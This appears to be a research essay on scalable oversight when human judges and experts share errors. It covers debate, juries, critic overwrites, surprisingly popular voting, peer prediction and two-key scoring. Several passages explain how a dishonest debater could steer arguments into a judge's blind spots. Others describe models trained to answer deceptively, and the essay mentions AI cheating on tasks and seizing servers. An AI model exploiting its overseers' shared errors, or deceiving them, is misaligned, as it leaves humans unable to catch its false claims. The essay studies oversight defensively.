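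In both experiments, the people who wrote the answer key did not share the judges' errors. Rahman and colleagues took their key from the scientific literature, and their debaters could quote that literature. If the literature itself contained an error, the quotations would favour the wrong side. A debater defending the hot hand in 2010 would have faced 25 years of contrary published research. It could still have won by listing the eight possible results of three coin flips, which any patient judge could check, but it would have had to find that argument first. Carro and colleagues wrote their statements themselves, and no expert in the subjects verified them, so their key may contain errors too.

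The benefit for people doesn't carry over reliably to AI judges. Carro and colleagues instructed models to hold a false belief about each subject and then showed them the debates. After debate, accuracy fell from 13% to 8% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 17% to 6% for GPT-5.2, but rose from 4% to 20% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models may have been following the instruction rather than failing to change their minds, so these results are weak evidence about beliefs that a model picked up in training. Without that instruction, models started with much higher accuracy, and debate significantly helped only GPT-5.2. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate beat consultancy only when the weaker judge was above a certain level of capability.

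### Deferring to the assistant

A simpler way to help a judge than debate is to let the judge talk to an AI assistant. Bowman and colleagues' participants did this and beat both the assistant and unaided people. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the transcripts in *Confirmation Bias* and suggest that participants may have done so simply by answering the questions they knew and copying the assistant's answers to the rest.

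The published scores fit this explanation closely. On MMLU, which gives four options per question, a person alone scored 57.2%, about what someone would get by knowing 43% of the answers and guessing the rest. The assistant alone also scored 57.2%. If a person answers the 43% they know and copies the assistant on the other 57%, the expected score is 43% + 57% × 57.2%, or 75.6%. People with the assistant scored 75.4%. The calculation assumes that people can tell which answers they know and that the assistant does as well on the rest as it does overall, so the match may be partly luck.

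The transcripts also suggest that cross-examining the assistant was not the main source of the gain. Participants exchanged fewer messages with the assistant on the questions they got right (4.5 on average) than on those they got wrong (5.6), and they did best when they sent none. Each extra message was associated with 7% lower odds of a correct answer. People probably also send more messages about harder questions, so the messages may not have caused the errors. But if cross-examination had been the main source of the gain, we would expect longer conversations to help at least a little. Recchia and colleagues found no such pattern on QuALITY, where participants had no time to read the whole story and so could rarely answer from their own knowledge.

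If people mostly defer to the assistant, a better one raises their score without making them better at oversight. With an assistant that is right 95% of the time, the same strategy would score about 97%. On the questions they can't answer, the overseers would still approve every mistake the assistant made.

In a preliminary experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people difficult two-option questions and access to GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time. Half of the people could only talk to the model and were right 69% of the time. The other half also read a single-turn debate, in which the model argued for each option. They were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

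In the main experiment, which allowed more time, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban. They saw an answer from GPT-4 and could check it online. Half also received questions from GPT-4 meant to guide their research. The guidance gave no overall advantage, and both groups became more confident in the model's answer after researching it, even when it was wrong.

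Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. The answer key could expose the wrong answers in their study, so a correct source presumably existed somewhere. If textbooks repeat a mistake, even an unbiased search would tend to confirm it. Recchia and colleagues caution that their results provide little evidence about more elaborate methods, such as debates with many turns.

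### Juries

Researchers can also use several judges instead of one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* starts with a theorem by Condorcet, an 18th-century French mathematician. If each member of a jury is more likely to be right than wrong, and their errors are independent, the majority becomes more reliable as the jury grows.

The same mathematics works against a jury whose members are more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose jurors have a 60% chance of being right on an ordinary question, and a 30% chance on questions where a common misconception misleads them. On a test where 80% of the questions are ordinary and 20% involve the misconception, the majority would be right this often:

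| Jurors | Ordinary questions | Misconception questions | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 54% |
| 11 | 75% | 8% | 62% |
| 101 | 98% | Almost never | 78% |

As the jury grows, its score on the whole test keeps rising but can never pass 80%. Its verdicts on the misconception questions become more misleading, because the majority is consistently wrong there. A model that learned from these verdicts would get a much more consistent signal in favour of the misconception than it would from one juror.

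A more varied jury does better. If five of the 11 jurors don't hold the misconception and are right 90% of the time on the questions it affects, while the other six are right 30% of the time, the majority is right 73% of the time. If all 11 are right 30% of the time, the majority is right only 8% of the time. The organisers don't have to know which jurors are better informed, but they do have to recruit some. Recruiting only experts won't help if every expert has learned the same false rule.

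In Carro and colleagues' experiment, most of the improvement in accuracy came from the debate rather than the jury. After reading a debate, about 61% of individual judges were right, compared with 62.5% of majority votes. Weighting the votes by confidence raised the majority vote's accuracy to 65.3%. Confident judges were more often right, unlike the experienced judges in the sentencing experiments. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy.

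Panels of AI models show more clearly what happens when jurors are alike. Carro and colleagues set up juries of three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, giving most of the copies a true or a false belief and the rest the opposite one. Going from three judges to seven made no significant difference. In panels of three, a judge who alone was right abandoned the right answer during discussion 26% of the time, while a judge who alone was wrong switched to the right answer 18% of the time. When panels had to agree on a verdict, the accuracy of those with a well-informed majority fell from 93% to 82%.

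Panels of different models did better than panels of copies of one model. With seven judges, discussion raised the mixed panels' accuracy from 58% to 64%, while the accuracy of panels of copies fell from 51% to 48%. The judges in the mixed panels also had different personas, so it's unclear whether the models or the personas made the difference. Models from different companies can also share many errors. Hossain and colleagues found that ten AI judges were equivalent to only about 3.5 independent ones.

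### Choosing where to put the lie

In an ordinary quiz, a judge who is wrong about 1% of questions approves about 1% of wrong answers. A dishonest debater can win approval for wrong answers much more often, because it influences which question the judge has to answer. Alice chose 91 as her extra prime, and Bob had to dispute that number because the rest of her counts were right.

Suppose Alice defends a false claim by splitting it in two ten times, which gives 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible final questions. If the judge is wrong about 1% of them, a lie would get through on about ten. Alice needs only one, and a capable debater might know the judge's weaknesses well enough to find it.

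In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026), a cognitive scientist on UK AISI's alignment team, calls this steering arguments towards the judge's "cognitive blind spots". Voudouris proposes a jury as a partial remedy. If 11 jurors were each wrong about their own random 1% of the 1,024 final questions, the chance that any question would mislead six or more of them is less than one in a million, so Alice would almost certainly have no question in which to hide the lie. If all 11 were wrong about the same ten questions, she could hide it in any of those ten, just as she could with one judge. Voudouris therefore warns that juries can amplify errors that their members share.

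According to Carro and colleagues, a paper by Voudouris, Witte and Akata on judge hacking in recursive debate makes the theoretical case for varied juries. It also argues that a method must withstand the worst claims that a dishonest debater could steer towards. Carro and colleagues' own experiment did not test this, because their debaters had to defend statements that the researchers had chosen and could not look for claims that suited the judges' weaknesses. The rise from 41% to 58% therefore shows how debate does on a typical claim, but not on the claims a dishonest debater would pick.

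The debaters in Liu and colleagues' experiment could not choose their claims either, and persuasive tactics alone still moved verdicts by 8.6 points.

An opponent may offer some protection as debaters improve. In *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, researchers kept the judge fixed while making the AI system that argued before it more capable. As the system improved, the judge's decisions got worse under consultancy but stayed about as good under debate. However, debate barely beat the much simpler method of pooling the same judge's verdicts on randomly chosen parts of the image. The researchers think debate's results stayed steady mostly because the opponent kept the other system from exploiting the judge, and that the step-by-step exposure of lies described in Irving and colleagues' theory contributed little. When they also trained the judge, debate and consultancy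 performed about equally well.

### Letting the critic overrule the judges

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Geoffrey Irving proposes a form of debate that can succeed even when the judges share errors, provided people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions. Nobody needs to know which questions those are.

Alice argues that a claim is true and Bob argues that it is false. Bob may pick up to a fraction ε of all questions. Whenever the debate relies on a human answer to one of them, he can replace it with any answer he likes. Alice wins only if her argument survives these replacements.

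For example, suppose there are 1,000 possible questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can overwrite ten answers. People are wrong about six of the questions, and every expert makes the same six mistakes. Alice defends a false claim that relies on one of these mistakes. Bob replaces all six wrong answers with the right ones, so her claim loses its support. No human has to notice the errors, which makes the proposal more promising for shared errors than a jury. But it works only if Bob knows which answers are wrong and there are no more than ten of them.

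But Bob gets the same ten overwrites when Alice's claim is true, and he can use them to replace right answers with wrong ones. He can break a single chain of five answers with one overwrite. To be sure that one line of support survives, Alice needs at least 11 that share no questions. Claims like "the Earth is round" have that many lines of support. A new mathematical proof usually has one line of reasoning, so Alice would have to find many independent ways for people to check each step.

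Irving says that with debaters of unlimited ability, Alice can win exactly when her argument withstands errors in an ε-fraction of the answers. The outcome is less clear with more limited debaters, and he hopes further work will settle it.

Bob's set of questions could also be far too large to write down. Irving proposes saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, after Bob hears the claim but before the debate starts. Cliff decides whether to reject the human answer to each question that comes up. The designers reset Cliff after every question so that he treats them all consistently, and they test him on a random sample to check that he doesn't reject too many answers. But Cliff would need to have worked out in advance which answers Bob might want to reject in any possible line of argument. Irving would like to build Cliff up as the debate goes on, but he doesn't know how.

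### Everyday questions and the questions debaters choose

The limit ε is a share of the questions, so it matters which questions are counted. Irving describes two choices. One is a natural distribution, such as the questions people normally receive. The other is the set of questions that trained debaters end up putting to the judges, which he calls the induced distribution.

People's error rate in debates could be much higher than their error rate on everyday questions. Suppose people are wrong about 10,000 of a million everyday questions, or 1%. If debaters learn to steer 90% of their debates to those 10,000 questions, people will be wrong in 90% of debates. So a low error rate on everyday questions does not make ordinary debate safe.

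Bob's power to overwrite answers would close that gap if the designers measured his allowance against everyday questions, because he could still cover all 10,000 errors, however often the debaters asked about them. But he would also have too much power over rare topics. Questions about the inner workings of a new AI system, for example, may make up far less than 1% of everyday questions, so Bob could overwrite every answer about them. Alice could then never win an argument that relied on one of those answers.

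Measuring the allowance against the debaters' own questions stops Bob from doing this, because rejecting a subject would use up his allowance if debates often depended on it. The designers could also watch the trained debaters to see which questions they choose. But people may be wrong about more than 1% of questions that debaters have chosen for their difficulty. If people were wrong about 20% of them, Bob couldn't correct all the errors.

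Wei Dai, the commenter who asked how anyone could verify ε, also asked which claims have arguments that withstand so much interference. His example replaces the human judge with an imaginary machine that always correctly determines whether a given computer program will eventually stop. Alice wants to show that a particular program stops, but she can't prove it herself. If ε is a share of all possible programs, the programs relevant to hers are a tiny fraction, so Bob can overwrite all the machine's answers about them. Alice then probably loses, even though the machine's original answers were all correct.

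In reply, Irving suggested two ways to set ε. One is to check answers against teams with more expertise and time, but this also requires knowing the distribution of questions, which he calls hard. The other is to raise ε until the system stops making useful progress on a task, such as safety research, and then lower it a little, which he admits "isn't amazing". The second method would find the largest ε that the work can tolerate, but that could be smaller than the share of questions that people get wrong. If the research stalls once Bob can overwrite 2% of the answers and people are wrong about 5%, the protocol will approve some false claims. Irving's reply doesn't address the example of the machine.

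Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, thinks the proposal needs a richer theory of human error. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or manipulated, and manipulation pushes their mistakes in a predictable direction, so the error rate would depend partly on what the debaters do. An ε of 1%, carefully measured with rested people and neutrally worded questions, could still be too low for a judge who has just spent an hour listening to a skilled debater.

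## How can an error that every expert shares be found?

Finding an error that every expert makes requires information that their answers don't contain, such as a measurement, a proof, or the view of someone who learned the subject another way. Asking the same experts again won't reveal the error. The source of the extra information determines which shared errors a method can expose.

For example, suppose a circle of radius 1 rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. The small circle rotates four times, because its centre travels around a circle of radius 4, which is 8π long, and it rotates once for every 2π that its centre travels. The obvious but wrong answer is three, since the large circumference is three times the small one. In a talk on *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), Qiu, Carroll and Allen note that this problem appeared in the 1982 SAT, the American college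 entrance exam, and that the person who set it had the wrong answer.

A panel of people who found three obvious would have confirmed the answer key, but a test with two identical coins would have shown that it was wrong. The reasoning that gives three also predicts that a coin rolling once around an identical coin rotates once, and it visibly rotates twice.

### Proofs, experiments and forecasts

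A proof checker, such as Lean, is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules of logic. It doesn't rely on a reader's judgment of each step, so it can expose a gap that every mathematician in a field would overlook. But it doesn't check whether the formal statement matches what people wanted to prove.

Suppose an AI system has to prove that a payment program never takes an account below zero. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. If the AI system represents the balance as a natural number, it can prove the statement for any program, including one that pays out more than an account holds.

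A programmer who knows this convention would notice the problem. A misconception is harder to notice. Statisticians can formally prove the theorem behind 95% confidence intervals, and a psychologist who misreads these intervals might take the proof as confirmation of the misreading.

An experiment can expose any false belief that predicts the wrong result, even if every expert holds it. But people have to design the experiment and analyse the data, and the hot-hand researchers drew the wrong conclusion from sound data.

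Forecasts can reveal an error that every expert shares, because no expert can write the answer key in advance. Suppose every expert in a field gives a 90% chance to each of 100 unrelated predictions, and only 80 come true. If 90% had been the right figure, the number that came true would typically be within about three of 90, so the experts were almost certainly overconfident, however well they agreed with each other. Eight successes in ten predictions would be too little evidence to show this.

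Forecasts work best for events that are frequent and come soon. Developers can predict how often a model will cheat on next month's coding tasks and check the prediction then. A prediction that a future model won't seize control of its servers might be tested only once, when it's too late to correct an error.

### Answers that are more popular than predicted

Sometimes a few people in a panel are right but outvoted. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a method for finding their answer. Each person gives an answer and predicts what share of the others will give the same one. The method then selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, which gets more votes than people predicted.

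Their example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because they know Philadelphia is a large, historic city in the state, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. The minority who know the capital is Harrisburg say no and expect to be outvoted. So "no" gets more votes than people predicted.

Prelec and colleagues work through the numbers for an idealised crowd, in which two thirds say yes. If Philadelphia really were the capital, 20 out of 21 people (95%) would say yes. People know both figures but not which one applies. Someone who votes yes is two-thirds sure of it, and so predicts that 2/3 × 95% + 1/3 × 67% = 86% of people will vote yes. Someone who votes no is five-sixths sure of it, and predicts 1/6 × 95% + 5/6 × 67% = 71%. The table compares this with a question whose popular answer is right, whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina:

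| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| People who vote yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Yes votes predicted by yes voters | 86% | 50% |
| Yes votes predicted by no voters | 71% | 25% |
| Average prediction | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No (correct) | Yes (correct) |

The two columns have identical votes and confidence and differ only in the predictions, so no rule that uses only votes and confidence could get both questions right.

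Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 items about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. Overall, it made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge, where people mostly predicted that answers would split fairly evenly and the method had less chance to overturn the majority.

The art study is the closest example of an error that experts share. Professionals, mostly gallery managers, and students with no training in art guessed the prices of 90 artworks, and both groups tended to guess low. For a piece worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of pricing it above $30,000, but a majority of the professional panel did so only 10% of the time. The professionals all knew that expensive art is rare, and the vote counted this shared knowledge once for every voter. The surprisingly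 popular rule removed the bias because it needed only about 25% of the votes to call a piece expensive.

The method fails when no expert knows the truth. Suppose 97% of experts say yes to a question whether or not the answer is yes, and the other 3% say no by mistake. If the experts predict on average that 98% will say yes, the method picks no. If they predict 96%, it picks yes. Neither result depends on the correct answer. The same small misjudgement of the consensus could also overturn a correct answer that nearly every expert knows.

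The method therefore has a better chance with confidence intervals than with the hot hand before 2018. Some statisticians read confidence intervals correctly and probably expect others not to, but few if any psychologists then knew what was wrong with the original hot-hand analysis. Chen, Mueller-Frank and Pai (2021), in *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs*, argue that the rule works only in a narrow set of cases, and propose asking people how strongly they believe an answer and how strongly they think others believe it on average. Small panels are also a problem, and many answer keys rest on one or two experts. According to *Robust Decision Aggregation with Second-order Information* (2023), predictions can't remove all the error when there are only two experts with different information, and sometimes don't help at all.

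Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, tried the method on forecasts, so the outcomes supplied the answer key. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, with the forecasts of the statistics site FiveThirtyEight for comparison:

| Events | Forecasters | Majority | Surprisingly popular | FiveThirtyEight |
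|---|---|---|---|---|
| 216 American football games | All students | 53.9 | 51.4 | 62.0 |
| | Best scorers on a football quiz | 59.0 | 60.2 | 62.0 |
| 110 US election races | All online workers | 79.1 | 80.0 | 86.4 |
| | Best scorers on a politics quiz | 79.6 | 82.7 | 86.4 |
| 465 basketball games | Mostly knowledgeable fans | 65.9 | 67.3 | 68.2 |

The surprisingly popular method beat the majority in every group that knew the subject, but only by two and a half games, three and a half races and six and a half games (a tie counts as half), margins that could easily be luck. Among people who merely rated themselves extremely knowledgeable about politics, it did worse than the majority, at 71.8% against 77.3%. FiveThirtyEight did better than any of the crowds. Its election forecast used polls, which are new information, while the method can only find what somebody in the crowd already knows.

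### Peer prediction

Peer prediction uses a related idea to rate the people who answer. Suppose Alice and Bob answer the problem about the two circles. Alice answers four and predicts that Bob will answer three. Bob answers three and predicts that Alice will too. Only Alice's prediction was right, so somebody who can't do the maths has a reason to trust her more. Qiu and colleagues point out that this works only if people are honest. Someone who answered 17 at random and predicted three for Bob would look as knowledgeable as Alice.

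In their method for AI models, several models answer a question but don't have to predict anything. A separate scoring model estimates how probable one model's answer is before and after reading another's. If reading A's answer raises the probability of B's answer from 20% to 50%, A earns ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.92 points. If the probability falls to 10%, A loses 0.69 points. Qiu and colleagues trained a model to give deceptive answers, then trained it again on these scores and recovered most of the lost accuracy. The scoring model was about 60 times smaller than the model it scored, and nobody had to supply correct answers.

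The proof shows that if the models share the same background beliefs, no model gains by being the only one to answer dishonestly. If their background beliefs differ, this still holds approximately, as long as there are many varied models. But the proof counts an answer as honest if it reports what the model believes. If every model believes that the small circle rotates three times, they can all honestly say three, and the proof gives none of them a reason to say four, the correct answer.

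The results fit this worry. The correlation between peer-prediction scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.82 in biology and 0.02 in the humanities. In general knowledge it was −0.56, so higher scores went with lower accuracy. Popular misconceptions may be the reason, but the experiment didn't test this. In a group of four models, deceptive answers scored higher once at least two of the four gave them, although a smaller scoring model was less prone to this.

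The choice of scoring model matters a lot. In one comparison, the scores had a correlation of 0.19 with correctness when the scoring model had 0.5 billion parameters and −0.16 when it had 7 billion. Qiu and colleagues suggest trying several scoring models on tasks with known answers and choosing among them. That is sensible, but it again requires an answer key, and a shared error in the key could lead researchers to choose the wrong model.

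Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, applied the surprisingly popular rule to language models and found in theory that it did no better than majority voting. They think this is because language models have less of the systematic bias that the rule corrects in people. Their main proof assumes that the models' errors are independent once the right answer is fixed, which rules out shared errors. They extend their results beyond this assumption, but their explanation still fits poorly with Hossain and colleagues' finding that AI judges often err together.

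### Scoring the same test with two keys

Researchers could directly measure how much an expert-scored test misses by using questions where the experts' mistake is already known. For these questions, the popular answer would be wrong and there would be good evidence for the right one. The test would also include questions whose popular answer is right, so that participants couldn't do well by rejecting whatever sounded familiar. Novices would supervise an AI system with each oversight method, and the researchers would score every result twice, once against the answers of experts who hold the popular view and once against the correct answers.

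Suppose there are 100 questions of each kind, with two options per question:

| Method | Right where the popular answer is right | Right where it is wrong | Score from experts | True score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 70 | 30 | 70.0% | 50.0% | 20.0 |
| Debate | 80 | 45 | 67.5% | 62.5% | 5.0 |
| Assistant with the same misconceptions | 90 | 10 | 90.0% | 50.0% | 40.0 |

The experts would rank the assistant first and debate last, although debate gave the most correct answers. Planted errors can't produce this result, because the experts recognise them.

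Some of the material already exists. Prelec and colleagues had 25 dermatologists, with an average of 10.5 years' experience, judge from images whether 80 biopsied skin lesions were benign or malignant. Researchers could pick the lesions that most of the dermatologists got wrong, ask laypeople to supervise an AI system's diagnoses, and score the laypeople against both the dermatologists' votes and the biopsies. A biopsy result also depends on a pathologist's judgement, but the pathologist looks at different evidence from the dermatologists. The 80 general-knowledge questions are another source, since most people in a pilot study answered 39 of them wrong. For instance, only 30% knew that Portuguese is the official language of Mozambique.

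No published experiment appears to have scored an oversight method with both answer keys. *EduPanel* (2026), which studies three AI agents that judge teaching videos, has a similar design. It measures the errors in experts' ratings, with and without AI help, against five versions of the right rating. AI help reduced the average error by 0.14 when the right rating was an adjudicated one and by 0.10 when it was a rounded average. But an average keeps any error that all the ratings share, and an adjudicator can remove that error only if they don't share it. Wen and colleagues compared human approval with a better answer key, but their evaluators were not experts.

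The two-key test would be hard to make realistic. A current model has probably read the correction to any well-known mistake, so an AI assistant could tell the novices the right answer, which it couldn't do for a mistake that nobody has found yet. Researchers could instead use a model whose training data ended before the correction, or train one to hold the misconception. Even then, the test would measure only how well a method handles shared errors, not how many there are.

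### Giving experts more time and help

Researchers can also compare the answers of rushed experts with those of a team that has more time, more specialists and a laboratory. This is one of Irving's suggestions for estimating how often people are wrong.

Suppose experts answer 1,000 questions, spending ten minutes on each. With two hours per question they change 60 answers, with a week they change another 20, and with two months another seven. Each step corrects about a third as many errors as the one before, so researchers might expect further work to correct only three or four more. But if the experts share a misconception that affects 20 other questions, and more time doesn't lead them to doubt it, the number of corrections at each step will be the same.

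Comparisons like this are good at finding slips and gaps in knowledge. UK AISI lists as an open question whether giving raters more time to reflect helps or hurts when their judgements train a model, since slower raters produce fewer judgements. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found that much longer working times did not reliably make lay raters more accurate.

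A team gains more when its members know different things. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* gives the example of a cardiologist who can't identify a patient's disease but knows that it isn't a heart disease. Such answers are enough to estimate an AI system's accuracy without a full answer key. Suppose each question has four options and a specialist rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. The system's wrong answers then match the ruled-out option a third of the time, and its right answers never do. If 5% of its answers match, about 15% are wrong. This method can expose an error that is common among general doctors but not among cardiologists. If the cardiologists wrongly rule out the true disease, their error distorts the estimate.

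### AI systems that make different mistakes

An AI system might find errors that all human experts share if its own errors are different. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) uses the same idea to study how a model that is right 60% of the time can reach 75% after learning from a teacher that is right 70% of the time. This is possible if each correctly answers some questions that the other gets wrong.

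Shi and colleagues compared people's errors with those of AI models on 3,957 questions from safety-related tasks, such as spotting deception. Committees of three lay raters were right on 62.5% of the questions and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet on 65.3%. The committees were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7%, so both were wrong on 22%. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on only 13%. Still, people's errors were less correlated with the models' errors (0.41) than Sonnet's errors were with those of Google's Gemini (0.60).

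These figures can't measure how often the AI was right and the experts wrong. Shi and colleagues required the answer keys to be at least 90% accurate, with support from experts or curated sources. If a key contains an error that the experts share, a correct AI answer is marked wrong.

Researchers can use an AI system's disagreements with a panel of experts to choose which of the panel's answers to test, although a disagreement doesn't prove the panel wrong. Suppose the panel agrees on 1,000 answers, 20 of which are shared errors, and the researchers can test only 100 by experiment. If they choose at random, they will find about two of the errors. If an AI system disagrees with the panel on 100 answers, including 12 of the 20 errors, testing those 100 will find all 12. The tests have to be experiments or proofs, because the panel would probably reaffirm its answers if asked to check them.

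The AI system also makes the other eight errors. Language models learn from what people write, so they may differ least from people on the misconceptions that everyone repeats. A model trained on biopsy results would be more likely to find an error that all dermatologists make than a model trained on dermatologists' opinions.

Working with an AI can also make people's mistakes more like the AI's. When Shi and colleagues showed raters a list of Sonnet's candidate answers, the raters' accuracy on the questions that Sonnet got wrong was 20.6%, compared with 36.7% for unaided raters. They suggest testing whether it helps to ask people for a judgement before showing them any advice.

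### Waiting for errors to surface

Perhaps none of this is necessary, since people tend to find shared errors eventually. Miller and Sanjurjo corrected the hot-hand study, and physicists gave up the aether.

But AI developers may not be able to wait that long. Suppose a field finds half of its shared errors within ten years, finding the same fraction of the remaining errors each year, and a developer releases a new model every six months. The field would find only about 3% of the errors before the next release, and 16% before the fifth. AI tools could speed this up, as they did with the faulty problems in FrontierMath. If they made discovery ten times faster, the field would find about 29% before the next release.

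Examples of corrected mistakes are also a biased sample, because they include only the errors that somebody noticed. People most easily notice errors with visible consequences, such as a program crash or a bridge collapse. Suppose every expert approves an AI system as safe when it has a 10% chance each year of causing a serious accident. There is a 59% chance that five years will pass without one, which will make the experts more confident in the belief that misled them. If an accident does happen, the experts will discover their error only if they trace the accident to that belief rather than to bad luck or a careless operator.
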